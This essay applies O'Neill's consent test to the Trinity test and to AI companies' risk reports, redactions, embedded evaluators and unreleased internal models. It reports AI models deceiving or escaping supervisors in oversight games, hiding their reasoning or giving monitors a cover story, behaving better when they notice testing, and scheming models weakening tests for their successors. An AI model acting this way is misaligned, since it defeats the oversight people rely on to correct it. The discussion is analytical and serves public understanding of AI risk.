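Their margin of safety narrowed at extremely high temperatures, but reaching those temperatures would have taken much larger bombs than anyone was then considering. Even with such bombs, light passing through the hot air would have picked up energy from the electrons and carried it away, through a version of the Compton effect.

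LA-602 concludes that it is unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But it acknowledges that its argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis, and it recommends further work. The report dates from August 1946, a year after Trinity, so it is only a rough guide to what the physicists knew beforehand.

The physicists differed in how confident they were. When Horgan asked, Bethe agreed that he had been completely certain. In October 1945, Teller wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi to argue that a hydrogen bomb would be safe. He said the risks had been greater at the first test, because their conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts, but his argument gave him a reason to exaggerate the contrast. Before the test, Fermi had jokingly taken bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. When the flash lasted much longer than he expected, James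 Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the project, thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, calculated that no nuclear explosion could ignite the Earth's atmosphere or oceans. The Trinity test therefore could not have ignited them. But O'Neill's consent test depends on the principle people acted on at the time, and Compton may have believed that he was accepting a small risk.

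### Compton's three in a million

The evidence for this is Compton's 1959 interview with the novelist Pearl Buck for *The American Weekly*. Later writers disagree about the number in it and what the number was for. According to Nautilus, Buck reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller, and says Compton calculated them before approving the test. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a paper on controlling AI, give the figure as three in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal.

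Bethe rejected the story. He wrote in 1976 that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that he denied there had ever been a probability of three in a million. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations.

The case for a real threshold is weak. It rests on one magazine interview from fourteen years after the test, and the standard that CounterPunch quotes contains no number. A calculation like the one in LA-602 doesn't produce odds either. It compares energy gained with energy lost, and the result is that the reaction would die out. A probability of disaster would therefore have to come from doubts about the calculation itself, which are hard to reduce to a few in a million. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg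 made this point in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), arguing that when an argument implies that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the chance that the argument is mistaken may be much larger than the chance it assigns to the disaster.

The consent test depends less on whether the number was correct than on whether anyone acted on it. If everyone in charge was as certain as Bethe, they thought they had nothing to disclose, and their maxim included no risk to the world. But if Compton weighed a figure and approved the test anyway, the risk was a significant part of his maxim, because he had made ruling out the danger a condition of building the bomb.

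### The fallout in New Mexico

The danger of fallout to people was clear without relying on a disputed probability. About 30,000 people lived in the area around the test site, according to Axios' *Trinity Test-area residents to finally get reparations 80 years later* (2025). The Army did not warn them before the explosion, and afterwards it falsely said that an ammunition store had blown up.

Axios attributes rare cancers among many of these residents and their descendants to the bomb. It describes poor Hispanic residents and members of the Mescalero Apache tribe holding bake sales to pay for treatment. Radiation causes cancer, but doctors usually cannot tell whether it caused a particular person's tumour. American compensation law avoids this problem by presuming that people who lived in certain places at certain times were exposed.

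Congress passed that law, the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, in 1990. According to Gizmodo, it initially left out the New Mexico residents downwind of Trinity. The law lapsed in 2024, but in 2025, eighty years after the test, Congress revived it and extended it to count all of New Mexico as a downwind area. The Albuquerque Journal reports that people may qualify for $100,000 if they lived in the state for a year between 1944 and 1962 and had one of 19 cancers.

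By November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) had approved more than 14,000 claims under the revived law and awarded over $1 billion. These totals also cover uranium workers and people exposed to other tests and to nuclear waste, so they do not show how many of Trinity's neighbours have received money. Some New Mexicans want the law expanded, and KANW's *New Mexico advocates back effort to expand federal radiation exposure compensation program* (2026) describes a bill that would give people another 15 years to apply.

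In the department's announcement, an official says that the recipients bore an increased risk of disease "to serve the national security interests of the United States". Kleingeld would probably count them as bystanders, even though this wording suggests that the government used them, because the bomb would have worked just as well if nobody had lived nearby. O'Neill's broader complaint, that they were not treated as persons, fits their case better. By paying them, the government acknowledged that complaint, but the payments cannot supply the missing consent because they came decades after the residents could have refused the risk.

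### Silence and a cover story

Both risks fail the knowledge condition, but in different ways. Before Trinity, the physicists kept quiet about the risk of igniting the atmosphere, though there is no sign that they lied. After the war, they discussed it openly. Bethe (1946) told readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins" against igniting the air or water. He argued that the air around a bomb would reach only about a million degrees, while the relevant reactions take millions of years even at the centre of an ordinary star, where the temperature is about 20 million degrees. *Time* reported that he also reassured a Senate committee.

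Bethe's article appeared before the Navy's bomb tests of 1946, so other scientists could check his reasoning in advance, which nobody outside the project could have done before Trinity. But LA-602, a secret report that his colleagues completed five months after the article, was more cautious than what the public had read.

The Army, by contrast, lied to the people of New Mexico, telling them after the explosion that an ammunition store had blown up. They had already been unable to refuse the test because the Army kept it secret, and the lie then kept them from deciding how to protect themselves from fallout. Fallout can go on exposing people for days or weeks through dust, rainwater, milk and vegetables. Residents who knew about it could have stayed indoors, thrown away food or left the area, but those who believed the Army's story had no reason to. The Army had a military reason to conceal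 the bomb, but it could have told people to leave without explaining what it was testing.

Neither group had the power to refuse, though the planners could much more easily have given it to the residents. If the planners had offered to move them, anyone who objected to the fallout could have avoided it without stopping the test. Nobody can move away from the atmosphere, so a person who objected to the global risk could have escaped it only if the planners had abandoned the test. One person's refusal would therefore have decided the matter for everybody else.

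Compton and Oppenheimer originally went ahead because they feared that German scientists would build a bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, so they no longer had that excuse by July. Compton's remark about Nazi slavery also suggests that he would not have accepted the excuse for a real risk to all of humanity.

### Does the size of a risk matter?

Someone might object that O'Neill's test leaves out the size of a risk. The test depends on whether people could know about a danger and refuse it, and the answers may be the same for a hidden danger of one in ten as for one of three in a million. But about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 deaths on average, while a one-in-ten chance amounts to 230 million.

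The test also seems to rule out ordinary activities. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar objection to people who oppose risky AI development on grounds other than its consequences. We might run somebody over on the way to work or give a friend the flu, and we do not ask their permission. Exposing others to a risk of death therefore cannot always be wrong. Decker adds that anyone who argues about which numbers to believe has already accepted consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong.

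A defender of O'Neill can reply that the risk from traffic is public and that people can refuse it collectively. Everybody knows that cars kill people, and voters can demand lower speed limits, stricter driving tests or streets without cars. A driver who follows the rules conceals nothing from the people she might hit, but a carmaker that hides a brake fault wrongs its customers even if the fault adds very little to the ordinary danger of driving. This reply distinguishes Trinity from a drive to work without relying on the size of either risk.

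But collective refusal gives each person much less power than O'Neill describes. A pedestrian who hates cars cannot stop traffic by withholding her agreement. She can vote against it and lose, and her children cannot even vote. If that is enough to make traffic acceptable, a majority could presumably impose much worse dangers on a minority in the same way. So the reply makes ordinary driving acceptable only by weakening the refusal condition. Even then, a hidden risk of one in a million still looks as bad as a hidden risk of one in ten.

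A better answer to the problem of size is to let the people at risk judge it for themselves. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing them all. They say no. If the chance were one in a billion, they might say yes, or wonder why he had asked. Because he asks his passengers, the driver does not need a theory of acceptable risk.

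The physicists disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel prizewinner who worried that the 1946 tests might ignite the sea, wrote that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. Bethe laughed at the idea. When experts disagree this much, it is hard to see why the planners' tolerance for risk should decide the question for everyone else.

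Decker suggests that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Perhaps they would, but this is hypothetical consent, which O'Neill rejects. Nobody has asked them, and they might refuse, as the passengers did.

The size of a risk also affects what a planner has to disclose. A surgeon should mention a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying on the operating table, but she need not mention the chance that the ceiling will fall in. She uses numbers to decide what an honest description of the operation must include, without working out whether the operation would produce the best results. So Decker is wrong that arguing about numbers makes someone a consequentialist. O'Neill gives no cut-off, though, and any sensible one would depend on the stakes as well as the odds. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is probably worth mentioning, even though the same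 chance of a bruise is not. We also need some other principle to explain why, among risks large enough to require disclosure, hiding a larger one is worse.

### The "Compton constant"

The story of Compton's figure has inspired a proposal for AI. Engels and colleagues, who include the physicist and AI safety campaigner Max Tegmark, use the name "Compton constant" for the probability that humans will lose control of an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark called on the companies building such systems to calculate it, and said it is not enough for them to "feel good about it".

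The paper studies one way of keeping control, which is to have weaker AI systems that humans trust supervise stronger ones. The researchers had AI models play games in which one model tried to deceive or escape from another. From the results, they estimated how often a supervisor would succeed against a system 400 points stronger on a chess-style rating scale. The estimates ranged from 9.4% in a simulated escape to 51.7% in a debate. The researchers consider these games much simpler than real supervision and hope that more realistic tests will eventually yield an estimate of the constant. Tegmark went further in The Guardian, putting the chance that a very powerful AI would threaten humanity's existence at 90%, by his own calculation.

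The paper also shows how repeated risks accumulate. Suppose developers build a series of superintelligent systems, each with the same probability *p* of causing a permanent loss of control. The chance that humans are still in control after *n* systems is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, this chance falls below one half at the seventh system. If *p* is three in a million, it falls below one half after about 230,000 systems. If the public agreed to a small risk once, that would not mean it had agreed to an indefinite series of them.

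Calculating the constant is much harder than calculating whether air will burn. Bethe and Konopinski could rely on well-tested nuclear physics, but there is no comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Engels and colleagues note that expert estimates range from negligible to so high that losing control is the default outcome. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.

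Tegmark thinks that if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on it, their figure would create the "political will" for global safety rules. They would have to publish it for that to happen. If Buck's account is right, Compton had a number before the test and the public learned of it fourteen years later. A developer that calculated its own constant and kept it private would be in Compton's position, and could no longer claim not to know the risk it was taking. If it published the number, people could judge whether the risk was too high, but they would still need some way to make the developer stop.

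## AI companies' risk reports and estimates: withheld, redacted or unreadable

The leading AI companies publish a good deal about catastrophic risk but rarely put a number on it. They usually describe it with words like "low", or say whether a model has reached an ability they consider dangerous. They also leave out some of what they know, and some of what they publish is too long and technical for most people to use. Whether this fails O'Neill's knowledge condition depends partly on why the number is missing.

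### What the companies publish

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more detail than its rivals. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from February, covers sabotage by AI models, AI speeding up research faster than society can handle, and AI helping people who are trying to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic rated the risk from new kinds of weapon "low", with "substantial uncertainty", and the other risks "very low", in two cases adding "but not negligible".

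The second Risk Report followed in August and is 186 pages long. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (AI systems behaving in harmful ways their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents had made it less certain. It also changed February's rating for known weapons to "low" after discovering that its safeguards had not covered some contractors.

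It is hard to tell how much such a change means. In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from a new model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the rating stayed the same even though Anthropic thought the risk had risen. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a close reading of the August document, the blogger Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and would himself lean towards "medium" for misalignment. American aviation regulators, by contrast, call a catastrophic failure "extremely improbable" only if they expect it no more than about once in a billion hours of flight.

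The main odds that Mowshowitz reports from the August document concern new biological weapons. Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make a weapon far worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. The estimates for the total risk run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would give. Mowshowitz thinks even the highest figure is too low, partly because he considers accidental releases more likely than Anthropic does. He can dispute specific steps because Anthropic published them.

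OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, mostly uses thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and for a Critical model it requires safeguards during development too. The company's own leaders decide what is sufficient, overseen by a board committee. OpenAI can also use the thresholds to warn the public. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. People could learn from this what the model might be able to do, but not how likely a disaster was.

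OpenAI also wants to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about how risky a system is. Other dangerous industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities keep emerging. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company had in place. For example, OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35-second figure is useful, but it doesn't show how often an order to halt fails.

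Google DeepMind's approach is similar to OpenAI's. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report on whether the model had reached any of them. Twelve companies have published such frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The frameworks describe how companies intend to handle risk, but not how much risk there is.

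### The numbers that leaders give

Company leaders have been more willing to give numbers when speaking for themselves. In a podcast interview in October 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for human civilisation at between 10% and 25%. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, said in March 2024 that he probably agreed with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, declined to give a figure in July 2025 but called the risk "non-zero".

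These are personal opinions, and Anthropic's Risk Reports do not adopt Amodei's. Five months after he gave his 25%, his company rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low". Both statements could be true, because Anthropic was rating the models it already had and Amodei was talking about how AI will turn out in the end. But Anthropic also says in the February report that its strategy is to stay at the frontier, which means building more powerful models. On O'Neill's account, the public would have to be able to consent to that underlying plan. A rating of this year's models covers only a small part of the plan, so Amodei's 25% is closer to what people would need to know.

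He has since given warnings without numbers. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) cites an essay from early that year in which he described a "serious risk" of an attack with casualties in the millions. People understand such phrases very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues had all agreed to the wording, but when he asked what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

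In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues against giving a single figure for AI risk. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He is right that the risk depends on choices, but so does the risk of surgery, and a surgeon can still tell a patient how often her operations go wrong. A company could likewise estimate the risk of its present plan and say how the estimate would change if it moved more slowly.

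Amodei's critics also doubt that the risk will be very small. Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and adds that Anthropic could not justify its strategy without the claim. Lifland (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk that small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. Without a figure for "very small", it is hard to tell how much Amodei and his critics disagree. A physicist might take the phrase to mean one in a million, while somebody who used to fear one in four might take it to mean one in a hundred.

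### When nobody has an estimate

A company may have no estimate to publish. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in August that it found the probabilities for automated AI research difficult to assess and had no consensus on a specific likelihood. In February it called the effects of speeding up other developers "inherently difficult to quantify". Anthropic openly acknowledged this opacity.

Such ignorance need not rule out consent, as first human trials of drugs show. In March 2006, six healthy men in London became the first people to take the drug TGN1412. All six survived, but they became dangerously ill within hours, even though their dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. Nobody could have given them reliable odds beforehand, but researchers can warn volunteers that drugs which seem safe in animals sometimes harm people.

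O'Neill's later work on medicine supports this view. In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), she and Neil Manson argue that nobody's consent is ever fully informed, and that it doesn't have to be. They treat consent as a waiver. A patient waives a particular protection, such as the rule against cutting people open, so that a surgeon can perform a particular operation, and a volunteer can waive his protection against being injected with an untested drug. Each has to understand what he is giving up and what for. The public does not waive any protection when a company announces that the risks of its work are uncertain.

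The admission also has to be informative. A volunteer would want to know the worst that might happen, what the researchers had already checked and when they would stop. Anthropic provided some of this information in February. It wrote that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to somebody developing a new weapon, and that its tests gave only general indications of the risk. But it still rated that risk "low". Anyone who read only the rating would think the company knew more than it did.

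A company that could attempt a risk estimate, but avoids it because the answer might look bad, cannot reasonably say later that it did not know. O'Neill rejected a similar claim from a couple who used no contraception and insisted that they never meant to have more children. Disagreement among the company's staff is also a poor excuse, because it could ask each of them for a number and publish the range.

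### When a company keeps its estimate to itself

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has no estimate or has one that it keeps private, perhaps in an internal memo or a confidential filing to a government. They sometimes get a hint. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave one of its models, Mythos 5, access to internal documents and messages, asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything, and published the answer. As The Next Web reports, the answer revealed that the decision to raise the misalignment rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It isn't known whether any of them had a numerical estimate in mind.

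Keeping an estimate of catastrophic risk private would fail the knowledge condition. Whether the silence is also deception depends on what else the company has said and done. In his lectures on ethics, Kant gives the example of packing his bags so that people who see him will think he is leaving on a journey. He does not count this as a lie, because he has made no statement and the onlookers have no right to know his plans. A company cannot use this defence if it misleads people about a danger to their lives, because they have a right to know about it.

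Suppose a company privately believes that its next model has a 5% chance of causing mass death. It is being secretive if it publishes nothing about the risk, but it is deceiving people if it publishes a report that rates the risk "low", because it knows that hardly anyone would call a 5% chance of mass death low. This fits O'Neill's description of deceit well, because the public sees a careful safety review and infers that the company has a plan they could accept, just as the lender infers an ordinary loan from the borrower's promise. A company could also deceive the public without making a false statement, by reporting only on the safest part of its work.

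There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this. It makes clear that its misalignment rating covers only current models, and Amodei gave his 25% estimate in public. But few people will have seen both the interview and the limit on the rating, so someone could be misled even though nobody intended it.

A company that publishes more has more chances to deceive, but publishing nothing also prevents consent, because people cannot consent to a plan they know nothing about. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, O'Neill argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that openness does not cure deception. People who know that everything they write will become public may shade the truth, as employers do when they write bland references. An AI company expects rivals, journalists and lawyers to read its risk report, so it has similar reasons to be bland.

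### Reports with parts removed

Anthropic removes some passages from its risk reports before publication. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) explained that some text would make misuse easier and some would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit", and it has given the same two reasons since. Marking a redaction is better than leaving text out silently, because readers then know that something is missing and can ask about it.

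The first reason is fairly easy to defend, because publishing instructions for getting around a safeguard against biological weapons would endanger the same people the report is meant to inform. They can understand the risk without the instructions, but they do need to know that the safeguard has a weakness, and a company can usually disclose that much.

Commercial sensitivity is a weaker reason for redaction, since the company benefits from the silence and other people bear the risk. Anthropic does weigh the public's interest against its own, but the public cannot check its judgment without seeing the redacted text. The redaction may still be harmless. People probably don't need to know a method for training models more cheaply in order to consent, just as a buyer doesn't need to know the wholesale price of a kettle. But if a company's safety tests no longer work and it redacts that fact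 as commercially awkward, it withholds information people need in order to consent.

Outsiders have checked some of the redactions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and saw five passages that are missing from the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also draws on a draft of an internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on evidence the public cannot see. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to ask all such reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate.

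In the most serious known redaction, Anthropic removed an incident entirely from the August report. The model that reviewed the draft described this incident as among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models are aligned. It wrote that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". It also described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair but published the report without fixing the problems, for lack of time. It deserves some credit for printing the criticisms. But the review took 24 minutes and was written by a Claude model assessing a report on Claude models, as the review acknowledged.

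Other omissions leave no visible gap. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic describes the failures in the August report as a "representative sample". He thinks the report reflects well on the company if that is true, and badly if the company left out the worst failures. The public cannot check whether the sample is representative.

### Reports that few people can use

Even a complete and truthful report can fail the knowledge condition if the people affected cannot understand it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, recommends the full 186-page document to anyone with the time and "a high tolerance for formal risk-decomposition prose". Mowshowitz writes about AI for a living, so he has more time and training for reading the full document than most of the people a catastrophe would kill. He still found it "a rough one to fully get through" and apologised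 in advance for any mistakes.

O'Neill anticipated this problem in the Reith Lectures, where she warned that transparency can produce a flood of unsorted information, which only confuses people unless they can sort and judge it. In their 2007 book, she and Manson criticise treating information as something one person can simply hand over to another. They think of informing as something people do together, which succeeds only if the audience can follow what the speaker says and has some way to judge whether to believe it. A hospital that gives a frightened patient a forty-page consent form may have protected itself against a lawsuit without informing him.

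A summary would help, and Anthropic put one at the front of the February report. But it rates each risk in only a word or two, and readers can't tell what a rating covers without reading further. In August, the misalignment rating covered harm that a model causes on purpose and, according to Mowshowitz, excluded sloppy code and honest mistakes. A reader who assumed that "low" included accidents would be wrong and would have no reason to suspect it.

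Comparing one report with the next is harder still because the standards change. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. The Next Web found that it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic thinks its models may already give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the change, but someone told only that the models were below the threshold would not learn that they may already give this help. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, observes that the company can rewrite its safety policy at any time, so the policy depends mainly on trust.

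Long reports are still useful because specialists need the detail to find mistakes, which they can then explain to everyone else. For example, The Next Web considered the lapse in the weapons safeguards the most serious problem in the August report, though most of the news coverage had led with the misalignment rating. O'Neill approves of this division of labour. In the Reith Lectures she recommended that institutions give an account of their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. Few of us can check an aircraft's wiring, but we can ask whether the inspectors are competent and who pays them. The knowledge condition requires experts whom people have good reason to trust and who can see what the company has left out, but it doesn't require everyone to become an expert.

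### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei (2026) proposed a way to provide such experts. He admits that a company reporting on itself chooses what to include and omit. He therefore wants each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, ongoing access like that of its employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei now wants the law to require them at every frontier company, along with a waiting period before a company uses a new model in its own research.

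Evaluators with this access could read the redacted passages, notice incidents that a report leaves out and ask staff for their private estimates. They could also test the models more reliably. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave better than usual. This could mislead an outsider who can only type questions into a finished model. Someone who can see inside the model and examine its training is more likely to notice the change in behaviour.

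Lifland supports the proposal, along with Amodei's calls for mandatory risk assessments and outside testing. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Lifland agrees that this is "better than trusting the companies" to weigh their own risks, but he expects officials to face disputed judgements that nobody yet knows how to settle. If an evaluator could only observe, the company would still make those judgements.

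Evaluators who depend on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and working beside its staff every day may make them sympathetic to it. It also matters who can order a review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic's mission, can demand an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, but had not done so by August 2026. In September OpenAI backed California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors, which could make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill.

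Confidentiality is a more basic problem for O'Neill's test. If evaluators see everything but may publish only what the company permits, a few more people know the secret but the public is no better informed. Amodei cites the government supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervision has the same problem, because supervisors keep their warnings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved warnings against it. The bank's customers had not known about them and had no reason to move their money.

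Bank supervisors keep quiet partly because publishing a warning could start a run on a sound bank. AI evaluators have less reason to, because people can't withdraw from a catastrophic risk as depositors withdraw their money. Evaluators could publish their own estimate of the danger, say how far it differs from the company's, and list the subjects the company would not let them write about. This would do much to meet the knowledge condition. Meeting the refusal condition as well would require giving someone accountable to the public the power to stop the work.

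## Unreleased AI models used inside the companies

An AI company's most capable model is often one that it has not released, and outsiders may not know that the model exists, let alone what it can do. The company may already be using it to write code or run experiments for its next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this internal deployment, defined as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it.

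### How far ahead the unreleased models are

On 24 November 2026 Axios described a widening gap between what the best AI systems can do and people's ability to control them. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said the models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a "cover story". According to the sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release the models safely. Some insiders think researchers will solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

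Mills does not name the sources, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist. But the companies' announcements support what the sources say about the models' power. On 20 November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model had already helped to prove hundreds of other mathematical results. In both cases the public learned how capable the model was from results it had already produced. Learning this from a proof is harmless, but Mills's sources describe equally rapid advances in cybersecurity and AI research.

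It is harder to say how long companies hold models back. Stix and colleagues found only a few public examples. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. A more recent gap may have lasted only weeks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026) that on 3 November 2026 OpenAI published a score of 0.875 on an engineering design test for what it called a newer internal model. The version then on sale, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.594. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have been the internal model.

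Even a short delay between building a model and releasing it can matter when progress is fast. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that a delay of the same length now means a larger difference in ability than it used to. He also expects the delay to grow. Before a release, a company has to build safeguards, design an interface, deal with lawyers and teach the model skills such as making slides, none of which helps it build the next model.

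### Why an unreleased model can endanger outsiders

In *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, Bengio and Stix (2025) argue that companies' private AI development threatens society, including people who never use AI. Bengio is one of the most cited computer scientists, and Stix led Apollo's report on how this threat could arise.

Customers can usually do little more with a chatbot than send it requests. A model used inside a company may have large amounts of computing power, access to the company's code, and perhaps permission to change the software that trains or monitors other models. It may also have fewer restraints. Developers experiment with, but do not release, "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers also have less commercial reason to test a model thoroughly if no customer will see it. Stix and colleagues stress that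 they are partly guessing, because companies disclose so little about internal use.

The risk is greatest when models help to build their successors. Apollo's researchers call an AI system "scheming" if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a scheming model writes the training code for the next model, it could pass on its goals or weaken the tests that would reveal them. The next model is more capable, so the company gives it more of the research. People check a shrinking share of the work because the models write code faster than people can read it. After several rounds, there may be nobody at the company who understands its systems well enough to correct them, and by then the systems may be too powerful to shut down. Everyone would be exposed to the result, including people who had never heard of the company.

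None of these steps is certain. When Stix and colleagues wrote their report in April 2025, researchers had seen AI models scheme only incompetently and in controlled tests. But companies have since gone a long way towards automating their research. Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it had reached the threshold it had set for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

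Perfectly obedient models could also cause trouble. Governments and the public judge the pace of AI mainly by the products they can see. If internal models make research much faster, a dangerous new ability could appear before anyone outside the company has prepared for it. Stix and colleagues also worry that a few people in control of such models could accumulate power unnoticed.

An unreleased model can affect people outside the company even without building its successor. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

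### Why companies hold models back

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It says this is to prevent misuse. That is a good reason not to sell a model, since a stranger might use it to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, but it does not justify everything the company might do with the model internally.

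An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. Some of Anthropic's actions fit this statement. It delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January for its next generation of models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Constantin adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

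OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. But slower releases alone would widen the gap between when a company starts using a model and when the public gets it. If the company still uses each new model for research as soon as it is ready, the public will know less about the models that matter most.

Patel thinks it makes no sense to call a model too dangerous for the public and then let it develop the next one. He compares this to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park, then leaving it at home with a baby. If a company's monitoring cannot catch a model helping a stranger make a weapon, he argues, it cannot be relied on to catch a group of models corrupting their successors' training data. He concludes that the problems a company must solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it must solve before letting the model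 build another.

Patel's argument goes too far. A model that does whatever its user asks would be very dangerous in a terrorist's hands and much less so in a careful researcher's, so a company can consistently use it and refuse to sell it. The argument works much better when the danger comes from the model itself. If staff fear that a model deceives the people monitoring it, as some of Mills's sources do, restricting it to staff does not remove the danger.

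### What the public can know about an unreleased model

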